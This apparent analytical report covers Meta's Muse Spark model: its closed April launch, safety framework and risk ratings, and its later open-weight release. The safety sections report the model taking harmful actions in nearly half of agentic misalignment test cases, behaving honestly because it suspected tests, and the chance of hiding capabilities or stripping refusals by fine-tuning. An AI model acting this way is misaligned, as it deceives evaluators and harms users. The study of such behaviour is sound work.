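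The framework allows open releases. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on launch day, that its standards apply equally to open models, API access and closed models. But the tests depend on the type of release. For a closed release, Meta considers attackers who can only send the model requests. For an open release, it also considers attackers who can train the model further, and it does some of that training itself to estimate how capable the model could become. Meta also has to update its safety report if it makes a closed model open.

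These rules make it hard to publish a high-risk model. Meta would have to show that its safeguards withstand further training, or that the model isn't very dangerous without them.

The April framework replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta changed the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical ones from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". It made these changes the day before it launched a model that it rated high risk before safeguards were applied.

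The policy changed less than its new wording suggests. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* described the old rule as a ban on releasing a high-risk model in its current state, so Meta could still have released a safer version. Meta had also committed to stopping development only if it could not mitigate a critical risk.

Meta made another part of the framework stricter. The old standard was mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now the model only has to be a material factor in one. More models should therefore count as high risk, and Meta can't as easily excuse a model by pointing out that similar ones are already available.

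The framework gives the final decision to Meta's chief AI officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk. Wang was the chief AI officer, so he helped decide whether his own lab's model was safe to launch.

### What Meta found in April

Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower after safeguards. It did not mention the high rating in its technical post or its post about the framework on April 8. The public learned of it from the full report almost three weeks later.

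The chemical and biological tests covered scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, biological design software and the attack tasks in the table above. On WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge that could be misused, Muse Spark scored 88.4 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4 (88.7) and slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.1). It was weaker with design software, scoring 46.2 against the other two models' 58.5 and 59.5. Meta described the model's biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting as substantially above the level of human experts.

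With its safeguards on, Meta AI refused 98.0 percent of the requests in BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4 percent, GPT-5.4 75.4 percent and Gemini 59.2 percent. The comparison may favor Meta, because it tested its own finished product but tested its rivals' models through their APIs, which excluded any extra protections in the rivals' consumer apps.

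The framework gives 80 percent as an example of a passing mark on BioTIER, so Meta AI passed easily. The example mark for attacks designed to get around the refusals is 40 percent, so a system could give unsafe answers to three out of five such attacks and still pass.

The low cybersecurity rating depended mainly on Muse Spark's limited ability. The model knew about as much as its rivals but was worse at using that knowledge. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, it solved 65.4 percent on the first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0 percent of a slightly smaller set. In another test, it solved none of the ten more realistic scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model struggled when an attack required sustained planning across a network, and concluded that it did not materially change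 the threat. Anyone who downloaded the weights would have received a model with the same weakness, although further training might have reduced it.

In its loss-of-control tests, Meta checks whether a model could make safety testing or monitoring unreliable. It found that Muse Spark struggled to pursue a hidden goal without getting worse at its assigned task. Meta also judged that the model wasn't good enough at research to speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to test it.

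A less reassuring result came from Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model will take harmful actions when it works as an agent. Muse Spark took them 47.7 percent of the time and Gemini 51.4 percent, while Claude and GPT-5.4 never did. The framework gives 50 percent as an example of the highest rate Meta would accept from a model with more advanced capabilities. Muse Spark was just under that limit, which Meta probably published after seeing the result. Meta said the test was not yet relevant to the Meta AI app.

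Loss-of-control risks also have little bearing on the choice between open and closed release, because Meta considers them about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company. If safety required keeping the weights private, it was because of chemical and biological weapons.

### What "given its deployment context" means

On launch day Meta wrote that, "given its deployment context", Muse Spark was within safe margins in every category of severe risk the company had measured. That context was Meta's own app and website, where it could filter answers, watch for abuse and change the system.

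Keeping the weights closed affected which tests Meta ran. In its safety report, Meta wrote that it left out tests of malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-funded groups develop new biological weapons, because it said the model was available only in Meta's products, "without an API". But Meta opened a private API preview on launch day. It may not have counted the preview because its framework treats access for a few vetted partners as a separate, limited deployment.

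The 98.0 percent refusal rate applies to the deployed system, which includes protections that a person with the weights could remove.

Meta's filtering of the training data would have been harder to undo than its other safeguards, because an attacker can't restore missing knowledge just by switching off a safeguard. But the high rating shows that Muse Spark still had plenty of dangerous knowledge after the filtering.

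The April report supports Meta's decision to host the model, but it can't show whether the weights were safe to publish. Meta's own rules would have required more tests before an open release.

### Apollo Research's finding

Meta let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examine a nearly final version of Muse Spark. In *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations, Apollo reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness, or recognising that it was being tested, that Apollo had observed. According to Meta, the model often called the situations it was given "alignment traps" and decided to be honest on the grounds that someone was testing it.

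If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its results are a poor guide to its behaviour with real users. Evaluators often detect this suspicion by reading the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) warned that detection will get harder because more capable models will probably be better at hiding their suspicion. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, among others, had speculated that they were being tested.

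Meta checked 20 evaluations and found evidence in three that Muse Spark's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Most were external tests whose materials were public, which may have made them easier to recognise. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 19.8 percent of samples from public tests but only 2.0 percent from Meta's internal ones. Meta concluded that the problem should not block the release.

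That conclusion was reasonable for chemical and biological weapons, because a model that hid its abilities would have looked less dangerous than it was, and Meta had already given Muse Spark a high risk rating there. The conclusion is weaker for cybersecurity, where Meta gave the model a lower rating because it performed poorly. Meta also admitted that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

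Apollo's finding supports both sides of the argument about open weights. Researchers with the weights could look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal calculations, without relying on its written output. But doubts about the test results are a reason to avoid a release that Meta can't undo.

### Was safety the real reason?

Safety was probably part of the discussion inside Meta. Axios's sources mentioned safety risks before the launch, Wang mentioned them later in his Bloomberg interview, and the April report is consistent with his remark about biological risks.

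Critics, including the reporter Mike Isaac, noted that Meta had not held back earlier releases for safety reasons. The criticism is fair for the main Llama models from Llama 2 onward. Meta had limited access to the first LLaMA partly to prevent misuse, but it dropped that approach within five months. Still, Muse Spark was far more capable than Llama 4, and a company can reasonably withhold a model that is stronger than those it has published.

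The timing is a bigger problem for the safety explanation, because senior members of the lab were already discussing a closed model in July 2025, before there was a finished Muse Spark to test. Meta also had no fine-tuning results to justify keeping the weights private. It may have seen the biological results, chosen a closed release and decided it didn't need fine-tuning tests. But if Meta had wanted to publish the weights and only safety concerns had prevented it, it would have had good reason to run those tests.

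Safety was a sound reason to delay releasing the weights in April, but Meta would probably have kept them private anyway. The new leaders' preference for closed models is better documented than the safety concerns and came before them.

### The safety case for Muse Spark Open

Meta continued to find high risks in later versions. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the multi-agent mode the same risk ratings as the original model. In July, Meta rated version 1.1 high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. The weights it published in October were for version 1.2.

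In its October announcement, Meta wrote that open weights carry their own "considerations" and that it had therefore given Muse Spark Open additional safety training. It had evaluated the model under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a policy it had renamed twice in less than two years, and said that the model met the thresholds for release.

Extra safety training is useful, but further training can weaken it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software support for fine-tuning the model and for reinforcement learning. An attacker could try to use that software to remove the model's refusals.

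If Meta kept its April rules for open release, it must have tested for this. The announcement includes no safety scores or explanation of how the model passed. Meta put the detailed results in the model card, which accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". As in April, it released the model before the full report.

The argument that releasing the weights would add little risk was stronger by October, because several capable Chinese open models had come out since the spring and attackers could download those instead. Lambert cited Kimi K3, released in July, and GLM-5.3, released in August, and judged that the best American open models were still behind the Chinese ones, even with Muse Spark Open. He was comparing general ability, so this does not show that the Chinese models were equally useful for making weapons.

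Outsiders can now also test Muse Spark Open without Meta's permission, including by trying the malicious fine-tuning that Meta left out of its testing in April. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 408 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of six H100 chips. Many university laboratories could run it, although fine-tuning it would take more computing power.

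## What did the decision change for developers and for open models?

Developers who already used Llama could keep using their copies, and Meta left the existing models available, but they lost the prospect of a better Llama. This mattered less in April 2026 than it would have two years earlier, because most developers starting new work with open models had already turned to other families, especially Alibaba's Qwen.

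### Reactions in April 2026

Investors welcomed the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose 6.5 percent on April 8, and prices quoted the next day in QOSHE's *Meta Stock Climbs 2.5% as New AI Model Muse Spark* (2026) imply a close of about $612. The Nasdaq index gained 2.8 percent on April 8 as fears about the Iran war eased, so Meta outperformed the index by 3.7 percentage points, only a little over half of its total rise.

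StockStory's *Meta (META) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2026) linked investors' optimism to Meta's move to closed technology, which they hoped would help the company profit from its AI spending. But newspapers had been reporting since December that the model might be closed. The news that day was that Meta had a strong model weeks earlier than expected. Morningstar's *Meta* stressed the model's quality, judging its test results loosely in line with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

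According to VentureBeat, some developers saw the change as necessary after Llama 4, while others thought Meta was "closing the gates" now that it had a model worth protecting. *Life After Llama* called the change "a significant loss for the developer community", many of whose members had built projects on Llama. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote in July that many people had felt the closed release as a loss. He understood Meta's decision but hoped the company would revisit it.

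Advocates of open models had different doubts about Meta's promise of later releases. In *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, Siegler questioned the timing, writing that the word "eventually" was "doing a lot of work". He stood by his earlier prediction that Meta would publish only older or smaller models, as Google and OpenAI did. The experts who spoke to The New Stack the day before the launch expected another licence with commercial restrictions, like Llama's, and little information about training.

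However, Siegler thought that releasing Llama openly from the start had failed, and he was not calling for Meta to return to that approach. A Zapier writer and self-described fan of open models later called the move away from Llama sad but understandable, given the competition from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

### Stay, switch or buy access?

Suppose that by May 2026 the hospital from the earlier examples had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on its own discharge summaries. With each weight rounded to 4 bits, the model takes about 35 gigabytes and runs on one H100 chip.

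If the hospital kept Llama, it would pay only for the server and the staff who look after it. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the server would cost about $26,000 a year, however many summaries it produced. The model would not get better or worse at writing them, and it would have no information about drugs approved after its training unless the doctors' notes explained them. Software support was not an urgent worry, because many people still used Llama, which gave programmers good reason to maintain its tools.

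The hospital could switch to another open model without paying for the weights, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning, because its adjustments to Llama's weights would not fit a model with a different design. Training on a few thousand examples is fairly cheap, but checking the results takes longer. If doctors spent ten minutes on each of 300 test summaries, they would need 50 hours for every model they tried.

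Chinese models would often have a simpler licence than Llama's. According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), which reprints a China Daily article, Hugging Face examined 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters, of which 59 percent used the Apache 2.0 licence and 22 percent the MIT licence. Both licences allow commercial use and modification. A hospital could run Qwen on its own server without sending patients' notes to China. Its board might still refuse a Chinese model, in which case the hospital could try OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would also fit on one H100 at 4 bits per weight.

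With API access, the hospital wouldn't need a server, but it would have to send the notes to an outside company. It couldn't buy access to Muse Spark in May, so it would have had to use one of Meta's competitors. Zuckerberg later said that comparable models cost about four times as much as Muse Spark 1.1. At that ratio, a summary from a competitor's model would cost 6.4 cents. A hospital producing 100 summaries a day would pay about $2,300 a year, far less than the rent on its server. The server would be cheaper only above roughly 1,100 summaries a day.

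VentureBeat reported that companies running Llama themselves paid 88 percent less than they would for a proprietary API. On these assumptions, the hospital would need to produce more than 9,000 summaries a day to save that much. Hospitals outside the United States could also lose access to the API. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) mentions a brief ban that summer on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

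A hospital with a working Llama model could keep using it and test a replacement when it had time or found a task Llama did badly. A hospital starting a new project in May had little reason to choose Llama, but that was already true before Meta launched Muse Spark.

### How far had Llama already fallen?

The best evidence comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study first published on the day of the launch. It tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and also used data from the model marketplace OpenRouter.

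| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, September 2025 | 323.7 million | 325.4 million |
| Total downloads, March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million |
| Share of new derived models, early 2024 to mid-2024 | Peaked at 44% in August 2024 | 1% in January 2024 |
| Share of new derived models, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |

Before Muse Spark came out, Llama had already lost three quarters of its peak share of derived models, which developers make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing model. Derived models are better evidence than downloads of what developers choose to build on. Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one.

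On OpenRouter, Llama's share of the text that open models processed fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, eight months before Meta launched a closed model. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was in the top ten, and some people were probably still using Llama there. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from early 2026, says "2025 saw the end of Llama".

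People were still using Llama. It was downloaded about 152 million times between September and March, or roughly 800,000 times a day, according to Lambert and Brand's totals. In late May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B were each still the most downloaded model of its size. Neither Llama 4 model was in the top ten for its size, although both had been out for more than a year. Many developers had stayed with Llama 3 rather than move to Llama 4.

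The closed launch didn't cause an obvious drop in downloads. In August, Hugging Face counted 227 million downloads of Meta's models so far in 2026, or about a million a day. This figure covers all of Meta's models and the counting methods differ, so Llama downloads could have fallen modestly, but not collapsed.

Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads over the same period and 418 million for Google's models. Alibaba gives a larger figure for Qwen, 3 billion. Rai reported it as six months of downloads, but CCPIT described it as an all-time total that includes downloads from other sites.

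According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), 44.0 percent of the 2026 papers that used only one family of models used an open-weight one. Qwen accounted for about half of those papers, and Chinese families, including Qwen, for 60.5 percent.

Publishing Muse Spark's weights in April would probably not have changed these rankings much by August. Downloads change slowly, and The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reported that no model released in 2026 had reached the site's top 25. In addition, most people download models far smaller than Muse Spark probably was. The decision mattered more for developers who wanted a powerful American model they could run themselves.

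### Open models from April to August 2026

Chinese developers released several strong models within weeks of Muse Spark. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 became the first open-weight model to top SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult programming test, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). New versions of Kimi and DeepSeek followed on April 20 and 24. In May, Brand and Lambert (2026) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that all the leading open laboratories had released models within a month.

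How close these models came to the best closed ones depended on the task. The blogger alckasoc (2026) judged that the leading Chinese open models had caught up on agentic coding, at about a third of the cost of running closed models, but still trailed on the hardest reasoning tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models in five areas and found that open models lagged behind the American frontier by a growing margin. Its broader tests are better evidence of overall ability, but a company that only wanted help with programming could reasonably give more weight to the coding results.

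In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reports that the model took first place on a public leaderboard for web design code, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The venture capital firm also reports that Chinese open-weight models held nine of the top ten places on OpenRouter, with Nvidia the only American company on the list.

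American developers had other open models to choose from:

- Google's Gemma 4 came out around the time of Muse Spark. It handles images and audio, runs on consumer hardware and has an Apache 2.0 licence.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by late May, six times as many as any other model of its size.
- Nvidia's Nemotron family had helped bring the company's downloads to 30.7 million between August 2025 and late March 2026.
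- The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, had 14.8 million downloads over the same period, driven by its OLMo models.

Lambert and Brand compared models of different ages and sizes by dividing each model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size group at the same age. A score of 1 means the two had equal downloads. Among American models, gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 six months after release, and Nemotron 3 Super scored about 11 after two months. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. Developers were clearly willing to use American open models that suited their needs.

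The United States lacked a very large open model. Hugging Face found that the largest open models from Chinese laboratories each month in 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In most months, the largest American ones had fewer than 130 billion. Larger models can usually do more when developers train them well. Releasing Muse Spark's weights in April might have filled this gap, if the model was large enough. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, filled it in October.

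Smaller companies were also releasing open models. In June, Brand and Lambert (2026) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#22)* that open releases no longer came mainly from a handful of mostly Chinese companies, citing newer contributors such as Zyphra, Cohere and Poolside. This gave developers more choice and made them less likely to be left without open models if one company changed its policy.

### Alibaba also kept its best models closed

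Axios noted just before the Muse Spark launch that Alibaba was keeping some of its models closed, so developers who had left Llama for Qwen had no guarantee that they could download Alibaba's best work. Siegler suggested that large Chinese companies were becoming less open because they needed to make money from AI.

Alibaba kept its strongest models for paying customers, but this did little visible damage to Qwen's popularity, probably because most developers wanted the smaller models, which they could still download and adapt. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six competing organisations combined.

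Alibaba could also profit from its open models. Rai reported that Alibaba offered Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in regions such as Southeast Asia and Africa. A company could start with a free model and later pay Alibaba to run it.

Meta could have released a small open model alongside Muse Spark in April. That would probably have helped more Llama users than releasing Muse Spark's weights, since a hospital with one H100 could have run it. Instead, developers had to wait until August, when Meta released Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that interest in an open model typically lasts about six weeks, and that organisations that stop improving their models soon lose ground to those that release updates often. The four-month gap therefore hurt Meta, even though Llama had already lost most of its influence.

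### US policy on open models

The US government had been encouraging companies to publish models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the US to have leading open models and for start-ups and academics to have better access to computing. It left developers free to decide whether to publish their weights, so Meta's decision did not conflict with it. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million in support for Ai2 to build open models for science.

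By July 2026 that support looked less secure. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. The article presented the proposals as a response to Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 12, a few days before Moonshot unveiled that model, Lambert (2026) had already warned in *6 months to live for open models* that government action could leave open models permanently at a disadvantage.

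In a letter that Microsoft (2026) published, technology companies argued that open-weight AI could strengthen competition and American leadership. They defended distillation as a common technique and asked for targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models instead of sweeping restrictions. Foundation Capital wanted the United States to build its own open models rather than ban them.

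Open weights also had support from outside the industry. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argued that rules penalising open-weight models would give other countries the lead in developing them, and that these models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), submitted to a Senate hearing, argued that the government should require tests before a model's release, but that no testing rule should amount to a ban on open weights. This position is more careful because it recognises that developers can't withdraw published weights.

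Under a ban on Chinese models alone, a hospital that had switched from Llama to Qwen in May could have moved to gpt-oss or Gemma, and American companies would have had more reason to publish large models. Under a ban on all open weights, even Meta's promised open versions of Muse would have been in doubt. Either policy might have forced the hospital to pay to fine-tune and check a model again.

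## How did Meta return to open weights by October 2026?

Meta returned to open weights in two steps. On August 10, 2026, it released a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. It kept that promise on October 15 with Muse Spark Open. Meta did not announce a release of the April model's weights on either date.

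According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal in July and gave interviews to selected outlets as part of a media blitz about the battle with Chinese rivals. He had a political reason to speak up that summer, because the White House and Congress were considering limits on open-weight models. On the day of the Glimmer release, he made his case in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*.

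### The argument about the balance of power

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg mainly argues that AI is safer when many people have it than when a few do. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, courts would reach fairer results than they do today, when one side often has far better counsel. He applies the same reasoning to companies and to cybersecurity, where a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but everyone could secure their own systems if they all had one.

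The example works because opposing lawyers answer each other in the same case, in front of a judge. But with biological weapons, an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it and get it to millions of people. The attacker would still have a head start even if everyone had an equally good model.

Zuckerberg accepts part of this. He wants laboratories to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. But he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely used them, and he proposes changing the strategy if harmful cases start to appear. Meta could change its approach for a model it hosts, but not for copies people have already downloaded.

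On cybersecurity, he argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its faults. He adds that Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. Some critics replied that AI models had recently broken into companies' systems. Those incidents show that capable models can do real damage, but they count against open weights only if closed access would have prevented them. Similarly, the Hugging Face example shows that defenders can use open models, but not that they gain more from them than attackers do.

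His best answer to the head start problem is for laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training. Government engineers could then find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public got the model. This would help the systems they reached in time, but a small hospital that takes months to install updates would still be exposed on release day.

Much of the essay concerns access to AI, which Meta can provide without publishing weights. Zuckerberg promises a personal agent with a free version for billions of people, and says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This objection doesn't apply to Muse Spark as Meta released it in April, because anyone could use it for free. Most of the argument would support a free closed product equally well, although Fortune described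 the essay as an argument for American open-source AI. When Zuckerberg discusses open source directly, he calls it a force against centralisation and promises to resume releasing "some" open models soon.

### China and distillation

The argument about China applies more directly to open weights. Zuckerberg expects open models to make up a large share of AI use worldwide, and he wants the leading ones to come from the United States and its allies and reflect democratic values. He opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks Americans would then have to use worse ones. He wants the government to remove what he sees as American developers' disadvantages, mainly stricter rules on training data and pressure against distillation.

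He says that open models improve by learning from other models (distillation), and that the United States can't lead if it forbids this. But Meta's July API terms barred customers from using Muse Spark's answers to train a competing model without permission. A company can consistently want the law to allow distillation while restricting it by contract. Even if Congress allowed it, though, a start-up would have needed Meta's permission to build a competing open model from Muse Spark's answers.

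Zuckerberg also supports export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign laboratories, but those laboratories can use the weights Meta publishes. Kitson reports that Wang expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regarded foreign adoption as a good outcome. Supporting export controls while welcoming foreign adoption is consistent if Meta wants the world to build on American models, but less so if it wants to keep American technology ahead, because a Chinese company could study and adapt a very large model that Meta had paid to train. In October this probably gave Chinese companies little practical benefit, since Lambert still ranked the best Chinese open models above Meta's.

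### What will Meta's directors decide?

Zuckerberg announced in the August essay that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. He wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he encouraged other laboratories to set up something similar.

This would be an improvement on the April framework, which gave Wang a say in whether his own laboratory's model was safe to launch. Outside directors have less reason to rush a model out. How much they can do depends on whether they would review a model before its release and whether they could stop one that failed, and Zuckerberg didn't specify either. The timing matters most for open weights, because a review that finds a serious problem after publication comes too late to withhold them.

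The directors may not be Meta employees, but Zuckerberg controls the votes that elect them. They would need to be willing to oppose him, and he would have to let them stay on the board afterwards.

The directors' task covers safety, not the choice between open and closed models. Even if they found a model safe to publish, Meta could still withhold the weights for commercial reasons. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open in October, it didn't mention a review by the directors.

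### Muse Glimmer

Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark and designed for agentic tasks on consumer hardware, according to its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026). Because Meta had Muse Spark's weights, it could have trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's full word probabilities as well as its written answers, but the card doesn't specify the method.

Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended the model for privacy-sensitive work, such as document analysis and personal assistants. Several widely used programs could run it from the day it was released.

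In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka pointed out that Glimmer is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. He therefore thought Qwen3.6 27B, another dense model, was a fairer comparison than the similarly sized Qwen model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. Glimmer can take in about 131,000 tokens at once, half as many as Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 support without modification. That is ample for a patient's discharge notes but could be tight for an agent working on a large software project.

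The programmer Simon Willison tried Muse Glimmer on his own computer on launch day (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). The version he ran took up 18.16 gigabytes, leaving room for other programs on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. When he asked how logins worked in a software project, Glimmer searched the code with a series of tool calls before answering. It also described a photograph of two pelicans in detail. When he asked it to draw a pelican, all the parts were there but "pretty jumbled together". This was one person's quick trial, but it showed that an ordinary user could run the model as an agent without sending anything to Meta.

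Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no limit on a user's size, no list of prohibited uses and no rule about naming derived models. Willison called it a step up from the "janky" Llama licences. Glimmer could be used by the hospital in Lyon that couldn't accept the Llama 4 licence and by the American hospital that had been running Llama 3.3 70B on one H100. At 16 bits per parameter, Glimmer takes about 60 gigabytes, which leaves about 20 on an H100 for patients' notes and the model's calculations.

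Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* described the licence as a way to attract computer makers and software companies that won't build a product on a model whose licence has conditions. It also identified a drawback for Meta, which can train on requests and answers from customers who use the cheap contributor tier of its API but gets no data from people who run Glimmer on their own machines. Apache 2.0 also lets rivals use Glimmer's outputs to train their own models. These losses seem modest, because Meta could still collect data through its API and rivals had larger open models they could use the same way.

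Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggested that Meta had "read the room" because the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control over their models. This may have influenced how far Meta went in August, particularly its promise to open version 1.2. But the general plan was older, since Zuckerberg and Wang had both spoken of future open models in April, and Meta must have started work on Glimmer well before its release.

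### What exactly did Meta publish in October?

Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 to which Meta added more safety training for the open release. Meta had presented 1.2 as a coding-focused update to version 1.1. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had greatly increased the computing it used for coding tasks and had trained the model together with its coding agent, Muse Code.

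PyTorch's team at Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had put on sale in September. A base model is what pretraining produces, before developers train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Muse Spark Open does not include the further training that turned this base model into version 1.3.

The open model accepts text, images and audio. It has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, but it uses 42 billion for each token, only 1.4 times as many as Glimmer. Its size mainly affects how much memory it needs.

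### Could it run on a desk?

In its announcement, Meta advertised that Muse Spark Open could run on two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop computers for professionals. Some press accounts confused this model with Meta's other open model, Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Kitson, for example, wrote that Meta had optimised Glimmer for Mac Studios.

At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes of memory. Rounding to 8 bits halves that, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again.

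| Bits per parameter | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60 GB | 1,632 GB |
| 8 | 30 GB | 816 GB |
| 4 | 15 GB | 408 GB |

A Mac Studio with Apple's M5 Ultra chip can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so two can have up to 1,024. At 16 bits per weight, the model would not fit even on three. At 8 bits, it fits on two and leaves 208 gigabytes for the operating system and the intermediate results the model stores while processing text, which grow with the text's length. Meta's demonstration must therefore have used weights rounded to about ten bits or fewer.

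One Mac Studio could in theory hold the model at 4 bits, but engineers usually keep some of the weights at higher precision, so the files are larger than the table suggests. The Glimmer file that Willison ran used about 4.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, Muse Spark Open would take 494 gigabytes, leaving almost no memory for other uses.

Speed depends on how quickly the computer can read the weights. The M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes a second. At 8 bits, the 42 billion parameters used for one token take up 42 gigabytes, which the chip can read in 35 milliseconds. If the two machines take turns, each handling its own part of the model, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. With a dense model of the same size, they would have to read all 816 gigabytes for every token and would produce about 1.5 tokens a second.

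The hospital's discharge summary needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning and text. On the hospital's two Mac Studios, Muse Spark Open would take at least 70 seconds to produce it, plus the time to read the doctors' notes. A dense model would take more than 22 minutes. Muse Spark Open could write 100 summaries a day in a little over two hours, which is fast enough for the hospital. The same equipment would be much too slow for a large company whose employees all wanted answers at once.

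Meta tested the pair of computers on longer tasks. The model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an iPhone app for the social network Mastodon, and operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve to find and crop the best moments in a recording. Meta chose these demonstrations, and the announcement doesn't give a success rate.

An organisation that preferred data-centre chips would need 11 H100s to hold the model at 8 bits, and a standard server has only eight. Many users would find it easier to rent access to the model. On launch day, Meta listed seven platforms that offered it through an API, including Together AI, Groq and OpenRouter.

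### A licence with commercial limits

Meta wrote its own Muse Model License for the larger model instead of using Apache 2.0. The license has what Meta called "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others must pay or get permission. According to one press report, companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to host the model, but Meta's announcement doesn't give a figure. Unsloth's converted copy carries the same license, so developers can't avoid the terms by downloading that version.

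If the report is right, the rule protects Meta's API business more directly than Llama's limit of 700 million users did. A large cloud company could not use the free weights to undercut Meta's price without first reaching an agreement. A hospital that ran the model only for its own staff might not count as a host, but a large one would be wise to have a lawyer check before buying the equipment.

The European Union's AI Act is a poor explanation for the October release. Kitson connected Meta's open releases to the Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. Glimmer has a good claim to that exemption, but Muse Spark Open's claim is weaker because its licence restricts commercial use and its capabilities make a finding of systemic risk more likely.

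### How good was the open version?

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and Lambert agreed, though he ranked it behind the best Chinese ones. According to Kitson, the French company Mistral had also released a new competitor, a trillion-parameter open-weight model called Large 4. It might suit a hospital in Lyon that wanted a European supplier.

Meta's August results for version 1.2 are only a rough guide to the open model. They came from the hosted version, before the extra safety training, which can make a model refuse more requests or change how it handles a task. Rounding the weights can lower the scores further. A buyer should test the copy it plans to use, especially when renting from a host that doesn't disclose how much it has rounded the weights.

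### Which Muse models were open?

By late October 2026, Meta had published the weights of Glimmer and one version of Muse Spark. The table covers the main language models in the family.

| Model | Launch | Weights in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (the April model) | April 8 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | Closed |
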